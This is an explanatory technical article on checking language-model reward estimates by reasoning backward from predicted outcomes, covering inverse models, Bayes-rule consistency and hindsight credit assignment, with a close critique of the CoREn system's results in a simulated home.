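# Checking language-model reward estimates by reasoning backward from predicted outcomes

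## What does it mean to check a reward estimate backward?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. In long tasks the reward often arrives only at the end, so researchers have begun to use language models to score every step. This score, called a reward estimate, expresses how much a step or a state helps the task, and it often rests on a guess about what the step will lead to. In backward verification, a model checks that guess by starting from the outcome and reasoning back to what should have produced it, such as an action or an earlier state. If the result disagrees with the original account, that counts against the estimate.

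### A task as a sequence of steps

Suppose a household robot, or a text program simulating one, has to heat a dish of soup in a microwave. The dish starts on the counter, and the microwave door is shut. The *state* is the whole situation at one moment, including where the dish is, whether the door is open, and whether the soup is cold. An *action* is one thing the robot can do, such as "open microwave". A *transition* is one step of the task, made up of the state before, the action, and the state after. A sensible run has six transitions, one for each action: pick up the dish, go to the microwave, open the door, put the dish in, close the door, and start the microwave.

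The rule by which the robot chooses its actions is its *policy*, which is usually a trained model. The robot seldom sees the whole state. It gets an observation, perhaps a camera image or a line of text, and chooses on the strength of what it has seen and done so far. The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones usually counting for a little less:

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t$$

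Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

A *forward model* predicts the next state from the current state and an action, $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. An *inverse model*, or inverse dynamics model, infers the action from the states before and after it, $P(a_t \mid s_t, s_{t+1})$. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of over 400 works, treats the forward model as the core of a world model. It gives the inverse model a supporting role, mainly in helping a network learn which features of a scene its actions can change. Backward verification instead uses the inverse model to check reward estimates.

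### Where step rewards come from

Household tasks of this kind usually end in success or failure, so the robot gets a reward of 1 or 0 at the end and nothing before, which is called a sparse reward. Suppose the robot does everything right except start the microwave. The soup stays cold and the reward is 0, which doesn't distinguish the five correct steps from the missing one. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds a plate, picks it up and puts it in the cabinet without washing it. The whole attempt counts as a failure, even though the agent was right to find the plate and pick it up.

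*Credit assignment* means dividing a final result among the steps that led to it. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to sample size, because some common training methods use one final reward as their only sample of what every action in the run was worth. A dense reward, one for each step, would help, but labeling steps by hand is slow. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes most work on step-level reward models as an attempt to avoid hand labeling.

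Language models were an obvious candidate for estimating rewards because they already contain much everyday knowledge about kitchens. In the simplest setup, the model takes the current observation, the action and the instruction, and returns a score. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Offline Learning for Embodied Agents via Consistency-Guided Reward Ensemble*, used such scores to train a much smaller policy. Other systems train a dedicated scorer. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) cites AgentPRM, which rates actions by their promise and by their progress toward the goal.

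A second arrangement predicts the next state first and then scores the prediction. StateFactory, which Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, is a current example of the scoring half. A language model rewrites the text observation as a list of objects with attributes (dish; location: counter; temperature: cold) and rewrites the goal in the same form. The reward is the similarity between the two lists:

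$$\hat r_t = \frac{1}{|\hat g_t|} \sum_{k} \max_{i} \; \text{sim}(d_k, d_i)\, \psi(e_k, e_i)$$

For each goal object $e_k$, the system finds the best match $e_i$ among the objects in the state. It multiplies the similarity of their names, $\text{sim}(d_k, d_i)$, by the average similarity of their attribute values, $\psi$, and then averages over the $|\hat g_t|$ goal objects. Because of the multiplication, a hot mug scores low when the goal is hot soup.

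Shen and colleagues compared these rewards with reference values on 2,454 runs in five text environments. In one run from ALFWorld, a text-based simulated household, the task is to put a hot potato on the dining table. The reference reward rises from 0.17, when the agent reaches the counter where the potato lies, to 1.00, when the hot potato is on the table. ALFWorld itself gives a reward only at the end. The intermediate values are a convention. The expert needed six steps, so each step adds a sixth, however hard it was. On a scale where 0 means perfect correlation with the reference and about 0.71 means none, StateFactory averaged 0.297, against 0.322 for the best language model prompted to score progress directly. The more interesting result is probably that success on ALFWorld rose from 34.33% to 55.97% when StateFactory ranked candidate actions for a standard agent.

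### How a wrong prediction becomes a wrong reward

A scorer of this kind rates whatever state it receives. For example, if a robot is holding a dish in front of a closed microwave and considers the action "put dish in microwave", the forward model may predict that the dish is now inside. The scorer then returns a high reward because the dish is where the task needs it. In the real kitchen, the dish hits the closed door. The scorer rated the predicted state correctly, but the action doesn't produce that state, and a policy trained on such rewards can learn to skip opening the door.

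Errors like this do occur. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from ALFWorld in which an agent tries to take a soap bottle out of a garbage can. The forward model had records of similar successful pickups in its context and predicted that this one would succeed too. The environment returned "Nothing happens." *MiraBench* (2026), a test of video world models for robots, includes a similar case in which the model renders a gripper lifting a milk carton cleanly, although the real attempt failed. It attributes this "optimism bias" to training data in which most attempts succeed. Two cases don't show how often these errors happen, but in both the model wrongly predicted success, the kind of error that inflates a reward estimate. At least some developers guard against it. The forward-prediction prompt in *Steering Black-Box Large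 Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) gives a closed container as an example of an unmet precondition and instructs the model to predict the failure faithfully.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the forward model's own confidence could be used to check its predictions, scoring confidence as the average probability of the words in a prediction. On ALFWorld the mean confidence was 0.99, while the predictions' overlap with the true observations averaged only 0.76. Given two predictions of different quality, the better one had the higher confidence about 66% of the time, where chance would give 50%. That is enough for a rough filter, but it leaves plenty of room for a test that does not depend on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words.

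### Three questions to ask backward

To check a reward estimate backward, one hides the action, shows an inverse model only the states before and after it, and asks which action produced the outcome. For the shut door, the prompt might read: "Before: you hold the dish and the microwave is shut. After: you hold the dish and the microwave is shut. Which action came between: open microwave, put dish in microwave, or wait?" A good answer is "Wait." The agent actually chose "put dish in microwave", and because of this mismatch, the high reward for that step is no longer supported. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, base their method on this question, for agents that read images as well as text. Their motivating example comes from the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where an agent expects "up" to move a box and overlooks the wall behind it.

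*What must have been true before?* In this check, the action is known and the model has to recover the earlier state. For example, the prompt might be "The dish is now inside the microwave. The last action was 'put dish in microwave'. What must have been true just before?" The answer should be something like "You were at the microwave, the dish was in your hand, and the door was open." The next step is to compare each item with the recorded state. In this example, the record shows that the door was shut, so the claimed outcome cannot have followed.

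The answer has to fit the rules of the environment, though, which can differ from those of a real kitchen. *Just-in-Time Skill Retrieval via Long-Horizon State Tracking* (2026) gives its agent a written skill for heating food, which lists an open appliance among the things to check when heating fails. Yet in the ALFWorld run from Shen and colleagues, the microwave is closed when the agent arrives, and the agent successfully heats the potato without ever opening it. A checker that relied on common sense about microwaves would flag this step as an error even though it is correct.

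*Do the highly rated actions together reach the goal?* This question tests the whole set of scores together. For example, a prompt could read, "Task: heat the soup. The dish is on the counter and the microwave is shut. The highest-rated actions, in order, are: pick up dish, go to microwave, put dish in microwave, start microwave. Would they accomplish the task?" The answer should be "No, because nothing opens the door." The error is partly that "open microwave" was scored too low, and a check on a single highly rated step would not examine that score. CoREn, the system of Lee and colleagues, asks a language model a question of this form before it accepts a reward.

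The order of actions matters in such a prompt. *ReCAPA* (2026) includes instructions for making a successful run impossible by swapping two dependent steps, and its example puts an apple in the microwave before opening the microwave door. The altered run still contains every necessary action, so a question that lists the actions without their order might not reveal the flaw.

In *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?*, Qiu, Mower and colleagues (2026) use a related reversal, from the action back to the task. They estimate how probable the text of the instruction is, given the state and a candidate action. Their agents run on diffusion language models, which can fill in masked words in any position and so can mask the instruction and try to restore it. The aim is to stop agents from repeating an action that has just failed, which these models tend to do because the failed action is recent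 in the context. In its best ALFWorld setting with one of two models, the method raised success from 8.71% to 16.17%. It uses no outcome, predicted or observed, so it is more a related method than a case of backward verification.

### Predicted and observed outcomes

A checker can apply the action question to either the next state a forward model predicts or the one the environment returns. Published systems differ on this, and the choice can determine whether the check works.

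When the inverse model is given the observed outcome, the shut door causes a clear mismatch. Nothing changed, so the model outputs "wait", which differs from the chosen action. In the predicted outcome, however, the dish moves from the robot's hand to the inside of the microwave. The inverse model would naturally output "put dish in microwave", which matches the chosen action, so the false prediction passes. The action is easy to recover because the forward model generated the prediction from it. Asking what must have been true before the action is more likely to catch a false prediction, because it compares the prediction with something outside it, the recorded state of the door.

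To observe an outcome, the agent must first act, which may be slow or irreversible, and it learns only about the action it took. Predicted outcomes are available before acting and for every alternative. Gao and colleagues measured how much using real or predicted outcomes matters for ranking actions, though they did not test backward checks. At each step of an ALFWorld task, their policy proposed four candidate actions, and a critic, a model that estimates the chance of eventual success from a state, chose among the resulting next states. The agent succeeded in 70.4% of games when the critic scored the real next states, which the researchers obtained by trying each candidate in a copy of the environment. It succeeded in 66.4% with predicted next states and in 56.9% with a simple majority vote among the candidates.

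So the predictions kept most of the benefit, but their accuracy varied widely. They matched the true observation exactly in 99.7% of cases where it followed from what the agent had already seen, but in only 26% of cases where it revealed new objects. A forward model can predict with near certainty that opening the microwave leaves it open, but its prediction of what is inside is a guess. Reasoning backward from that guess adds no facts about the kitchen.

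Predicted outcomes can also be hard to tell apart from observed ones. In DreamGym, the training system in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025), a language model supplies both the next state and the reward. The agent receives that state as though an environment had returned it, but in a check it still counts as a prediction. Agents can also misread real observations. A transcript in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (2024) shows an agent trying to put a potato it never picked up in an open microwave. The environment returns "Nothing happens", but the agent then assumes the potato is inside. It closes the door, considers the task complete, and ends with a reward of 0. An inverse model working from that agent's summary of events, instead of the environment's text, would repeat the agent's mistake.

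### The goal lies outside the test

Backward verification tests the account of events behind a reward. None of the three questions tests whether the goal is a good one. Liu and colleagues separate the two in their training signal by using the task reward for what the agent should achieve and adding a smaller term for backward consistency. A dangerous plan can still be consistent. In a case from *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), a robot places a sealed plastic container in a microwave, which may cause a fire or an explosion if the oven runs. GPT-5.1, given the footage in short windows, correctly described the gripper picking up the container, placing it inside and closing the door, but rated every window safe. An inverse model could easily recover each of those actions.

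## Why should a correct prediction let the action be recovered?

Asking which action led to an outcome is a fair test of a prediction only if the forward and backward answers have to agree. Bayes' rule guarantees that they do, as long as both describe the same agent in the same environment. For a state $s$, an action $a$ and a next state $s'$, there are two ways to write the chance that the agent takes $a$ and ends up in $s'$:

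$$p(a \mid s)\,p(s' \mid s, a) = p(s' \mid s)\,p(a \mid s, s')$$

The left side starts with the choice of action and follows its effect. The right side starts with what happened and then attributes it to an action. Dividing by $p(a \mid s)$ gives

$$p(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{p(a \mid s, s')\,p(s' \mid s)}{p(a \mid s)}$$

The left side is the forward model's prediction. On the right, $p(s' \mid s)$ measures how plausible the outcome is, averaged over the actions the agent tends to take in $s$. The inverse model supplies $p(a \mid s, s')$. The denominator, $p(a \mid s)$, is the prior, or how likely the agent was to choose $a$ before the outcome was known. Dividing the inverse model's probability by the prior gives the factor by which seeing the outcome changes the probability of $a$. *World Action Verifier* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity to check robot world models.

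Suppose the robot is standing at the closed microwave with the dish in its hand and is equally likely to take any of four actions: open the microwave, put the dish in, wait, or go to the counter. Each action then has a prior probability of 0.25. Afterwards the door is open, and the inverse model gives "open microwave" a probability of 0.9. That is 3.6 times the prior, so an open door is 3.6 times as likely after this action as it is on average across the four. The ratio could be at most 4, which would require that no other action ever ended with an open door. Now suppose the camera points at a wall, so all four actions produce the same picture. The probability stays at 0.25, the ratio is 1, and the check provides no information about the prediction.

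The identity also shows that when a false prediction, such as the dish inside the shut microwave, passes the action question, the error is in $p(s' \mid s)$, which an inverse model doesn't estimate. This factor should be almost zero because none of the four actions gets a dish through a shut door.

### From outcomes to values

A reward estimate is often a claim about eventual success, so the useful backward question is about success too. The same algebra works with "the run later succeeds" in place of $s'$. Let $V(s)$ be the chance of success from $s$ if the agent simply follows its policy, and $Q(s,a)$ the chance if it takes $a$ first and follows its policy after that. The prior is now the policy's own probability, $\pi(a \mid s)$. Finally, $h(a \mid s, \text{success})$ is the probability that the agent took $a$ in $s$, given that the run later succeeded. Counted forward, the chance of taking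 $a$ and then succeeding is $\pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)$. Counted backward, it is $V(s)\,h(a \mid s, \text{success})$. Setting these equal gives

$$Q(s,a) = \frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})\,V(s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

This is a special case of a result by Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*. They wanted to know how relevant an earlier choice was to a known outcome, and their measure is the ratio $h/\pi$. It equals 1 if the action made no difference. It is above 1 if the action made the outcome more likely and below 1 if it made the outcome less likely. For a return $Z$ of any size, they prove that

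$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\,Z\,\frac{h(a \mid s, Z)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\right]$$

where the average runs over everything the policy does from $s$, including runs that never take $a$. If $Z$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the failed runs contribute nothing, the successful ones make up a share $V(s)$, and the simpler formula is left.

That average is useful in practice because a run can inform the estimate for an action it doesn't contain. In one test task, each state in a chain offers a shortcut straight to the goal. When the policy seldom took the shortcut, ordinary methods had few examples for estimating its advantage, and the hindsight estimates stayed closer to the exact value. The test tasks were very small, so a model could learn $h$ from examples of which action had preceded which outcome.

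Several 2026 papers apply the idea to language agents. *TreeHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) uses approximate ratios to choose which steps of a run to retry, since a ratio below 1 means success was less likely after the step than before it. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that replacing the policy's action with one drawn from $h$ raises the chance of success, on average, by the variance of $Q$ across actions divided by $V$. This gain is never negative, and it is zero only when all available actions are equally good.

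### When two answers conflict

Suppose that at the shut microwave the agent now chooses between just two actions, "open microwave" and "put dish in microwave", each with probability 0.5, and that $V$ is 0.3. A language model claims that $Q$ for "put dish in microwave" is 0.5. Rearranging the formula shows what this commits the model to:

$$h = \frac{\pi Q}{V} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.3} \approx 0.83$$

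If the claim is right, the agent took this action in about five out of six of the successful runs that passed through this state. The checker then prompts the model to estimate how likely it is that the agent tried to put the dish in at this point, given that the soup ended up hot. If the model's estimate is 0.5, the implied value is $0.5 \times 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.3$. This is the same as $V$, which would mean that the action made no difference, so the estimate conflicts with the model's earlier claim.

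The conflict does not show which statement is wrong, because changing any one of the formula's four numbers can remove it. For example, the two statements would be consistent if $V$ were 0.5, or if $\pi$ were 0.3. In this kitchen, an observer could identify the error, but only by knowing about the door. A blocked attempt leaves the robot where it was, so if there is no limit on steps, its chance of success is still 0.3 and the claimed 0.5 is wrong.

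Some claimed values can be rejected without asking a backward question. Since $h$ can't exceed 1, $Q$ can't exceed $V/\pi$, which is 0.6 here. The values of the two actions must also average to $V$, so a value of 0.5 for "put dish in microwave" leaves only 0.1 for opening the door, which should look suspicious. With those values, the formula from Zhao and colleagues gives a gain of $0.04/0.3 \approx 0.13$ from drawing actions from $h$, but the gain wouldn't be real because the values are wrong.

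The requirement that the actions average out to $V$ is an instance of the law of total probability, under which an overall probability must equal the weighted average of its parts. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven frontier models' answers satisfy this law, using questions about matters such as unreliable news sources and faulty pumps, not rewards. Each model gave the overall probability and the parts in separate calls. Within every model, larger gaps between the overall probability and the figure calculated from the parts went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Where the gap was large, the calculated figure was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash but in 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5, so a fixed rule about which answer to trust would have improved accuracy for one of these models and reduced it for the other.

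The result also depends on whether the model can see its first answer when it gives the second. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of related events. In separate chats, the answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single dialogue, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that can see its forward estimate can make the backward one fit, so agreement within one conversation is weaker evidence than agreement across two. But a mismatch across two conversations may only reflect unstable answers. This is probably less of a problem with more capable models. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models revise their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' rule, and Filbry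 and colleagues found that models allowed to reason at length came close to exact answers on simple problems.

### Conditions for recovering an action

Correct probabilities always satisfy the identity, but a model can't always name the action, because a correct prediction may leave several actions possible. Recovery needs actions with distinct effects, a visible state, little noise and a known prior. A check that doesn't account for these conditions will flag correct predictions.

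A correct prediction identifies the action only if that action's effect differs from the effects of the others. In the earlier four-action example, waiting and pushing the dish against a shut door both leave the kitchen unchanged, so an exact inverse model would give each a probability of 0.5. A confident "wait" is therefore one of two equally good answers. If the action was the push, that answer exposes a reward that assumed the dish had moved, but it would also count against a forward model that had correctly predicted no change. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) describes the same limit for continuous movements. An inverse model can recover the action if each action changes the model's internal representation of the scene differently. If the representation is the same for every image, the inverse model can do no better than give the average action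 every time.

**A visible state.** In one of Harutyunyan and colleagues' tasks, only the first choice matters. The agent then passes through states that look the same whatever it chose, until the final state reveals the consequence. An inverse model given only the next observation can do no better than the prior, while one given the final state can recover the choice. Setting a microwave to high or low power might work like this, if nothing shows the difference until the soup is hot. The theorem from Zhao and colleagues therefore assumes a state that contains everything relevant to the future, including the history the agent can see and the number of steps left. Real agents rarely have such a state. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) point out in *RELACE* that identical observations can come from different underlying states. For example, a closed microwave with an opaque door looks the same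 with or without a dish inside.

**Little noise** makes the action easier to recover. In another task from Harutyunyan and colleagues, each of two actions usually leads to its own state but sometimes to the other's. If the actions are equally likely and the mix-up happens 10% of the time, the action inferred from the resulting state is right with probability 0.9. At 30% this falls to 0.7, and at 50% the state carries no information about the action. Outside events can also cause errors. If a person opens the microwave while the robot waits, the inverse model will probably infer that the robot opened it. Noise that doesn't resemble the effect of an action is less of a problem. In a simple scene where the agent controlled one dot, Ivashkov and colleagues added a second dot that moved at random, and their trained representation left it out.

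**A known prior.** A backward probability of 0.9 is impressive if the prior was 0.25, but uninformative if the agent would have chosen the action 90% of the time anyway. Chakrabarti and Indurthi built their training method around correcting for the prior. They score each action with and without the final outcome in the prompt, then divide the first score by the second. On WebShop, a simulated online store, agents trained using only the score with the outcome succeeded in 75.78% of tasks, compared with 79.43% for the full method. The full method's results had a standard deviation of 2.74 points, so the difference is suggestive at most.

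The prior is hard to determine when actions are free text, because "open microwave" and "open the microwave door" are the same action with different probabilities. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* treats the prior as intractable and divides by the average backward score over all steps of the run instead. The formula requires the action's probability at the current step, but dividing by this average compares the action with what the agent did at other steps, so a routine action can look decisive. Chakrabarti and Indurthi stay closer to the formula by dividing by the score without the outcome. However, they average their scores, which they call proxies, over tokens (words or parts of words). This moves the ratio toward 1. For an action four tokens long, a true ratio of 3.6 becomes $3.6^{1/4} \approx 1.4$ at their neutral temperature setting. That is still correctly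 above 1, but multiplying it by $V$ no longer gives $Q$.

An inverse model trained on expert demonstrations takes its prior over actions from those experts. When an outcome fits two actions equally well, the model will favor the one experts choose more often, even if the agent under test behaves quite differently.

### Why agreement is not enough

Bayes' rule is a theorem, so correct values for all its terms must satisfy it. If the numbers violate the rule by more than estimation error can explain, at least one of them is wrong. However, wrong numbers can satisfy the rule too. If the model in the worked example had answered 0.83 to the backward question, all four numbers would have satisfied the rule, but the value of 0.5 would still have been wrong because the door is shut. This is a realistic worry because a model that overlooks the door when reasoning forward may well overlook it when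 reasoning backward.

Some errors cancel out completely. Suppose the true values in another state are $V = 0.3$, with $Q = 0.5$ for one action and $Q = 0.1$ for the other, and both actions are equally likely. If an optimistic model doubles these values to 0.6, 1.0 and 0.2, the backward probability for the better action should be $0.5 \times 1.0 / 0.6$, which is still 0.83. The backward question about success tests how the actions compare with one another, so it can't detect a model that overrates all of them by the same factor.

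The backward answer has to come from a source other than the values being checked, such as a separate question to the model or records of past runs. *GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) shows that $h/\pi$ reduces to $V(s')/V(s)$ when each action has one certain result and success depends only on the current state. Its training method uses this to avoid estimating $h$. A check that calculated $h$ this way from the values in doubt would be useless, because the result would automatically agree with them.

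Potash's results give some idea of how wrong a model can be even when its estimates agree. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's overall probability nearly matched the one assembled from its parts, its average error was equivalent to answering 60% when the truth was 50%. When the two probabilities were far apart, the error was equivalent to answering 84%.

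## How has backward verification been used on language-model rewards?

Lee and colleagues use the term "backward verification" for the step in their system CoREn that checks whether the highest-rated actions would together complete the task. CoREn is early work, from November 2024, and its main scoring model, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, is now several generations old. It is still worth examining closely because it applies the check to the rewards themselves and because its ablations (experiments that leave out one part at a time) give a rough idea of what the check contributed.

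CoREn is built for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded runs and can't try anything new during training. The language model therefore has to score actions with little information about the home. In Lee and colleagues' example of watering plants, "go to living room" and "go to balcony" both sound sensible, but the right choice depends on where the household keeps its flowerpot, which can't be checked during training. CoREn compares the model's scores with one another and with the model's answers to other questions. It then weights each comparison using the known success or failure of recorded runs.

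### From several scores to one reward

The language model scores each action under five different prompts. One contains only instructions, three add different worked examples, and one adds a written chain of reasoning. Scores run from −2, for an action the robot can't perform in its current state, to 2, for the action that should come next. According to *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), the conventional way to get a reward from a language model is to have it write out a discrete score like these as text.

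CoREn calculates three rewards from these scores. The plain vote takes the most common score across the prompts. The object check does the same but excludes prompts under which the model can't correctly name the visible objects relevant to the task. The backward check excludes scores for a different reason, in three steps.

CoREn first goes through the observations $o$ in a recorded run $\tau$ and, for each prompt, collects the action with the highest score at each observation. If $S_n(o,a)$ is the score for action $a$ under prompt $n$, the collected actions are

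$$H_n = \Big\{ \arg\max_{a} S_n(o,a) \;:\; o \in \tau \Big\}$$

The language model then has to judge whether the actions in $H_n$ would accomplish the instruction. If its answer is no, prompt $n$ loses its vote on every action in the list but keeps its vote on all the others:

$$R_n(o,a) = \begin{cases} \varnothing & \text{if } a \in H_n \text{ and the answer is no} \\ S_n(o,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

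The empty set $\varnothing$ stands for a missing vote. Finally, the reward is the score with the most remaining votes among the $N$ prompts:

$$r^T(o,a) = \arg\max_{r} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[R_n(o,a) = r\big]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if prompt $n$ votes for $r$ and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the robot is standing at the closed microwave with the dish in its hand, and the model lists the steps of the task under three different prompts. Under prompts A and B, the model leaves out opening the door and gives the same list: pick up dish, go to microwave, put dish in microwave, close microwave, start microwave. Under prompt C, the list also includes "open microwave", just before "put dish in microwave".

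| | "Put dish in microwave" | "Open microwave" | Would the list work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 2 | 0 | No |
| Prompt B | 2 | 0 | No |
| Prompt C | −2 | 2 | Yes |
| Plain vote | 2 | 0 | |
| Vote after the check | −2 | 0 | |

The check correctly changes the reward for pushing the dish against a shut door from 2 to −2, but it leaves the score for opening the door at 0, even though A's and B's lists failed because they lacked "open microwave". Since that action was never on their lists, their zeros stay in the vote and outnumber C's correct 2. The rule can remove a score that is too high, but not one that is too low. The partial repair is enough in this example because opening the door now scores higher than the push.

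A failed list also discards correct scores. Prompts A and B lose their vote on "pick up dish", which they had scored correctly. That does no harm as long as C still votes, but if all three lists fail, no votes remain and the formula doesn't define a reward. The formula also ignores which point in the run put an action on the list. If the model wrongly rejected C's list, C would lose its correct −2 for the push, because the same action is on the list as the best one later, once the door is open.

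The formula also has no rule for ties, which can easily occur when five votes are spread over five possible scores. The worked examples in the appendix don't settle how CoREn handles such details. In one about an apple sandwich, the votes that pass the backward check are 2, −2, −2 and 1, but Lee and colleagues give a reward of 2, which may just be a misprint.

A small network, which Lee and colleagues call the reward orchestrator, combines the three rewards. For each observation, action and instruction it outputs three weights that add up to 1, and the final reward $\hat r_t$ is the weighted sum. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference

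$$\Big( \sum_t \gamma^t \hat r_t - \alpha f \Big)^2$$

where $f$ records whether the run succeeded and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. Recorded success or failure enters the reward only here. The backward check itself relies on the language model's opinion of whether a plan would work.

### What the model has to answer

The appendix contains two prompts for the check. One gives the model the available actions, a proposed sequence and the instruction. The model must judge whether the sequence, carried out in order, could achieve the instruction, answering only "possible" or "impossible". The other prompt states that the sequence is incorrect because a later action depends on an earlier one that hasn't happened. The model must return the numbers of the steps that are in the wrong order.

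CoREn's prompts show the model every action in the sequence, whereas Liu and colleagues hide the action for the model to infer. CoREn's model probably reasons mostly forward, from the first action to a prediction about the last. The backward step comes afterward, when rejecting a whole plan removes the scores of its steps. The argument from Bayes' rule doesn't carry over directly, because CoREn never estimates the probability of an action given an outcome.

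The possible-or-impossible prompt also has no place for an observation, although the paper's main text describes the question as starting from one. So the model has to guess whether the microwave starts open or shut. If it starts open, a list without "open microwave" is correct, but a model that assumes it starts shut would reject the list.

Recorded runs could also cause false alarms. Lee and colleagues created failed runs by inserting random actions into expert runs. If a failed run ends early, its observations cover only part of the task, so the list of top-rated actions is too short to complete the instruction, even if the scores are good.

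The prompt about wrong order presupposes a mistake, so it can't confirm that a sequence is correct. It makes more sense as a follow-up after the answer "impossible". CoREn could then remove only the scores of the misplaced steps, but the published formula removes the whole list, and Lee and colleagues don't explain how they use the step numbers. The prompt also doesn't suit the soup example, because none of the listed steps is out of order and the missing step has no number.

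The same language model gives the scores and judges the lists, so it may repeat its mistakes. The two tasks also overlap, because the scoring prompt with written reasoning already has a category for actions such as putting an item into something closed. A second look at the whole plan could still help, since a gap between two steps is easier to notice when both steps are visible.

### Results in a simulated home

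Lee and colleagues tested CoREn in VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities, with 58 possible actions and 25 tasks such as microwaving salmon. They started from one expert run per task and expanded the data to about 8,000 runs. Gemini 1.0 Pro supplied the scores and answered the checking questions. A policy with 117 million parameters then learned from the rewards and acted without the language model.

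The test used 250 new instructions, ten for each task. Half spelled out most of the steps, and the other half were abstract, such as "Store your apple in the fridge for maximum freshness." The table gives the percentage of instructions that the policy completed with each combination of rewards.

| Rewards used in training | Detailed | Abstract |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 66.4 | 57.6 |
| Plain vote and object check | 64.8 | 52.0 |
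| Object check and backward check | 57.6 | 50.4 |
| Plain vote and backward check | 53.6 | 51.2 |
| Object check only | 52.0 | 45.6 |
| Plain vote only | 47.2 | 47.1 |
| Backward check only | 45.6 | 41.6 |

Adding the backward check to the other two rewards raised the success rate by 1.6 percentage points on detailed instructions (from 81 to 83 of 125) and 5.6 points on abstract ones (from 65 to 72 of 125). Over all 250 instructions, the gain is 3.6 points. A rough calculation that treats the instructions as independent gives a standard error of 4.4 points, so the gain could easily be chance. Training results also vary between runs, and Lee and colleagues report neither error bars nor repeated runs with different random seeds.

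Comparing the rows for the plain vote and the backward check alone best isolates the check's effect, because these rewards differ only in the filter. The filter made the policy worse, with two fewer successes on detailed instructions and seven fewer on abstract ones. These losses are the same size as the gains above. On this evidence, it would be hard to recommend the backward check as a replacement for a simple vote.

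The backward check has stronger support as one signal among several. In the table, success rose in all six comparisons that add it to one or both of the other rewards. When it was added to both, the policy's share of completed goal conditions (which gives credit for partly finished tasks) also rose from 67.9% to 74.5% on detailed instructions and from 62.3% to 68.3% on abstract ones. Perhaps the filter discards too many good scores to be useful alone, while the orchestrator can learn at which steps to rely on it.

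Another possible explanation is that the orchestrator benefits from any additional set of scores that differs somewhat from the others, whatever the reason. A control that dropped the same number of votes at random would help distinguish the two explanations. The other rewards also contributed more than the backward check. Leaving out the plain vote lowered performance by 8.8 points on detailed instructions and 7.2 on abstract ones, and leaving out the object check lowered it by 12.8 and 6.4. Even increasing the number of scoring prompts from five to seven added 3.2 points on detailed instructions, twice as much as the backward check.

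Real outcomes seem to have mattered a lot. When Lee and colleagues replaced the learned weights with a simple average of the three rewards, success fell to 53.6% on detailed instructions and 43.2% on abstract ones. In another test, they moved objects around the home, relabeled some of the recorded runs to match, and retrained the orchestrator without changing the language model's scores and checks. On eight tasks in the changed home, the policy completed 60.0% of detailed instructions and 45.0% of abstract ones. The closest competitor among systems that train a policy on language-model rewards completed 35.4% and 31.3%, but it had no way to use the new labels. This adaptation can't have come from the backward check, which contained no information about the new layout.

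The largest omission is the accuracy of the check. The paper doesn't report how many lists the model rejected, or how many of those rejections were correct. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that success detection and policy performance validate different properties of a reward model. The difference matters here because a policy can do well with a poor check if the orchestrator learns to give the check little weight. The data would have allowed a direct test. The model should answer "possible" for the 25 expert sequences and "impossible" for versions with a necessary step removed. Its answers would give a false-alarm rate and a detection rate, which are needed to work out when an unreliable filter does more harm than good.

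### Does a better model make the check work?

Lee and colleagues also ran the full method with four different language models.

| Scoring model | Detailed | Abstract |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| PaLM | 16.8 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 65.6 | 40.8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 66.4 | 57.6 |

The gap is very large, and backward verification may well need a capable model, but these results can't establish that. CoREn uses the language model to score the actions, answer the questions about objects and judge the lists, and a weak model could be bad at any of these. If LLaMA3-8B gave the right action a low score under most prompts, even a perfect backward check couldn't correct this, because the filter only removes scores. A better test would keep the scores from one model and change only the model that judges the lists.

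LLaMA3-8B's rewards were a poor basis for training another policy, but the model completed 68.0% of the detailed household instructions when it acted directly through ProgPrompt. ProgPrompt writes plans as short programs, and in this experiment it received the correct preconditions for every action. In CoREn, the model has to work out for itself what each action requires.

### Related methods from 2025 and 2026

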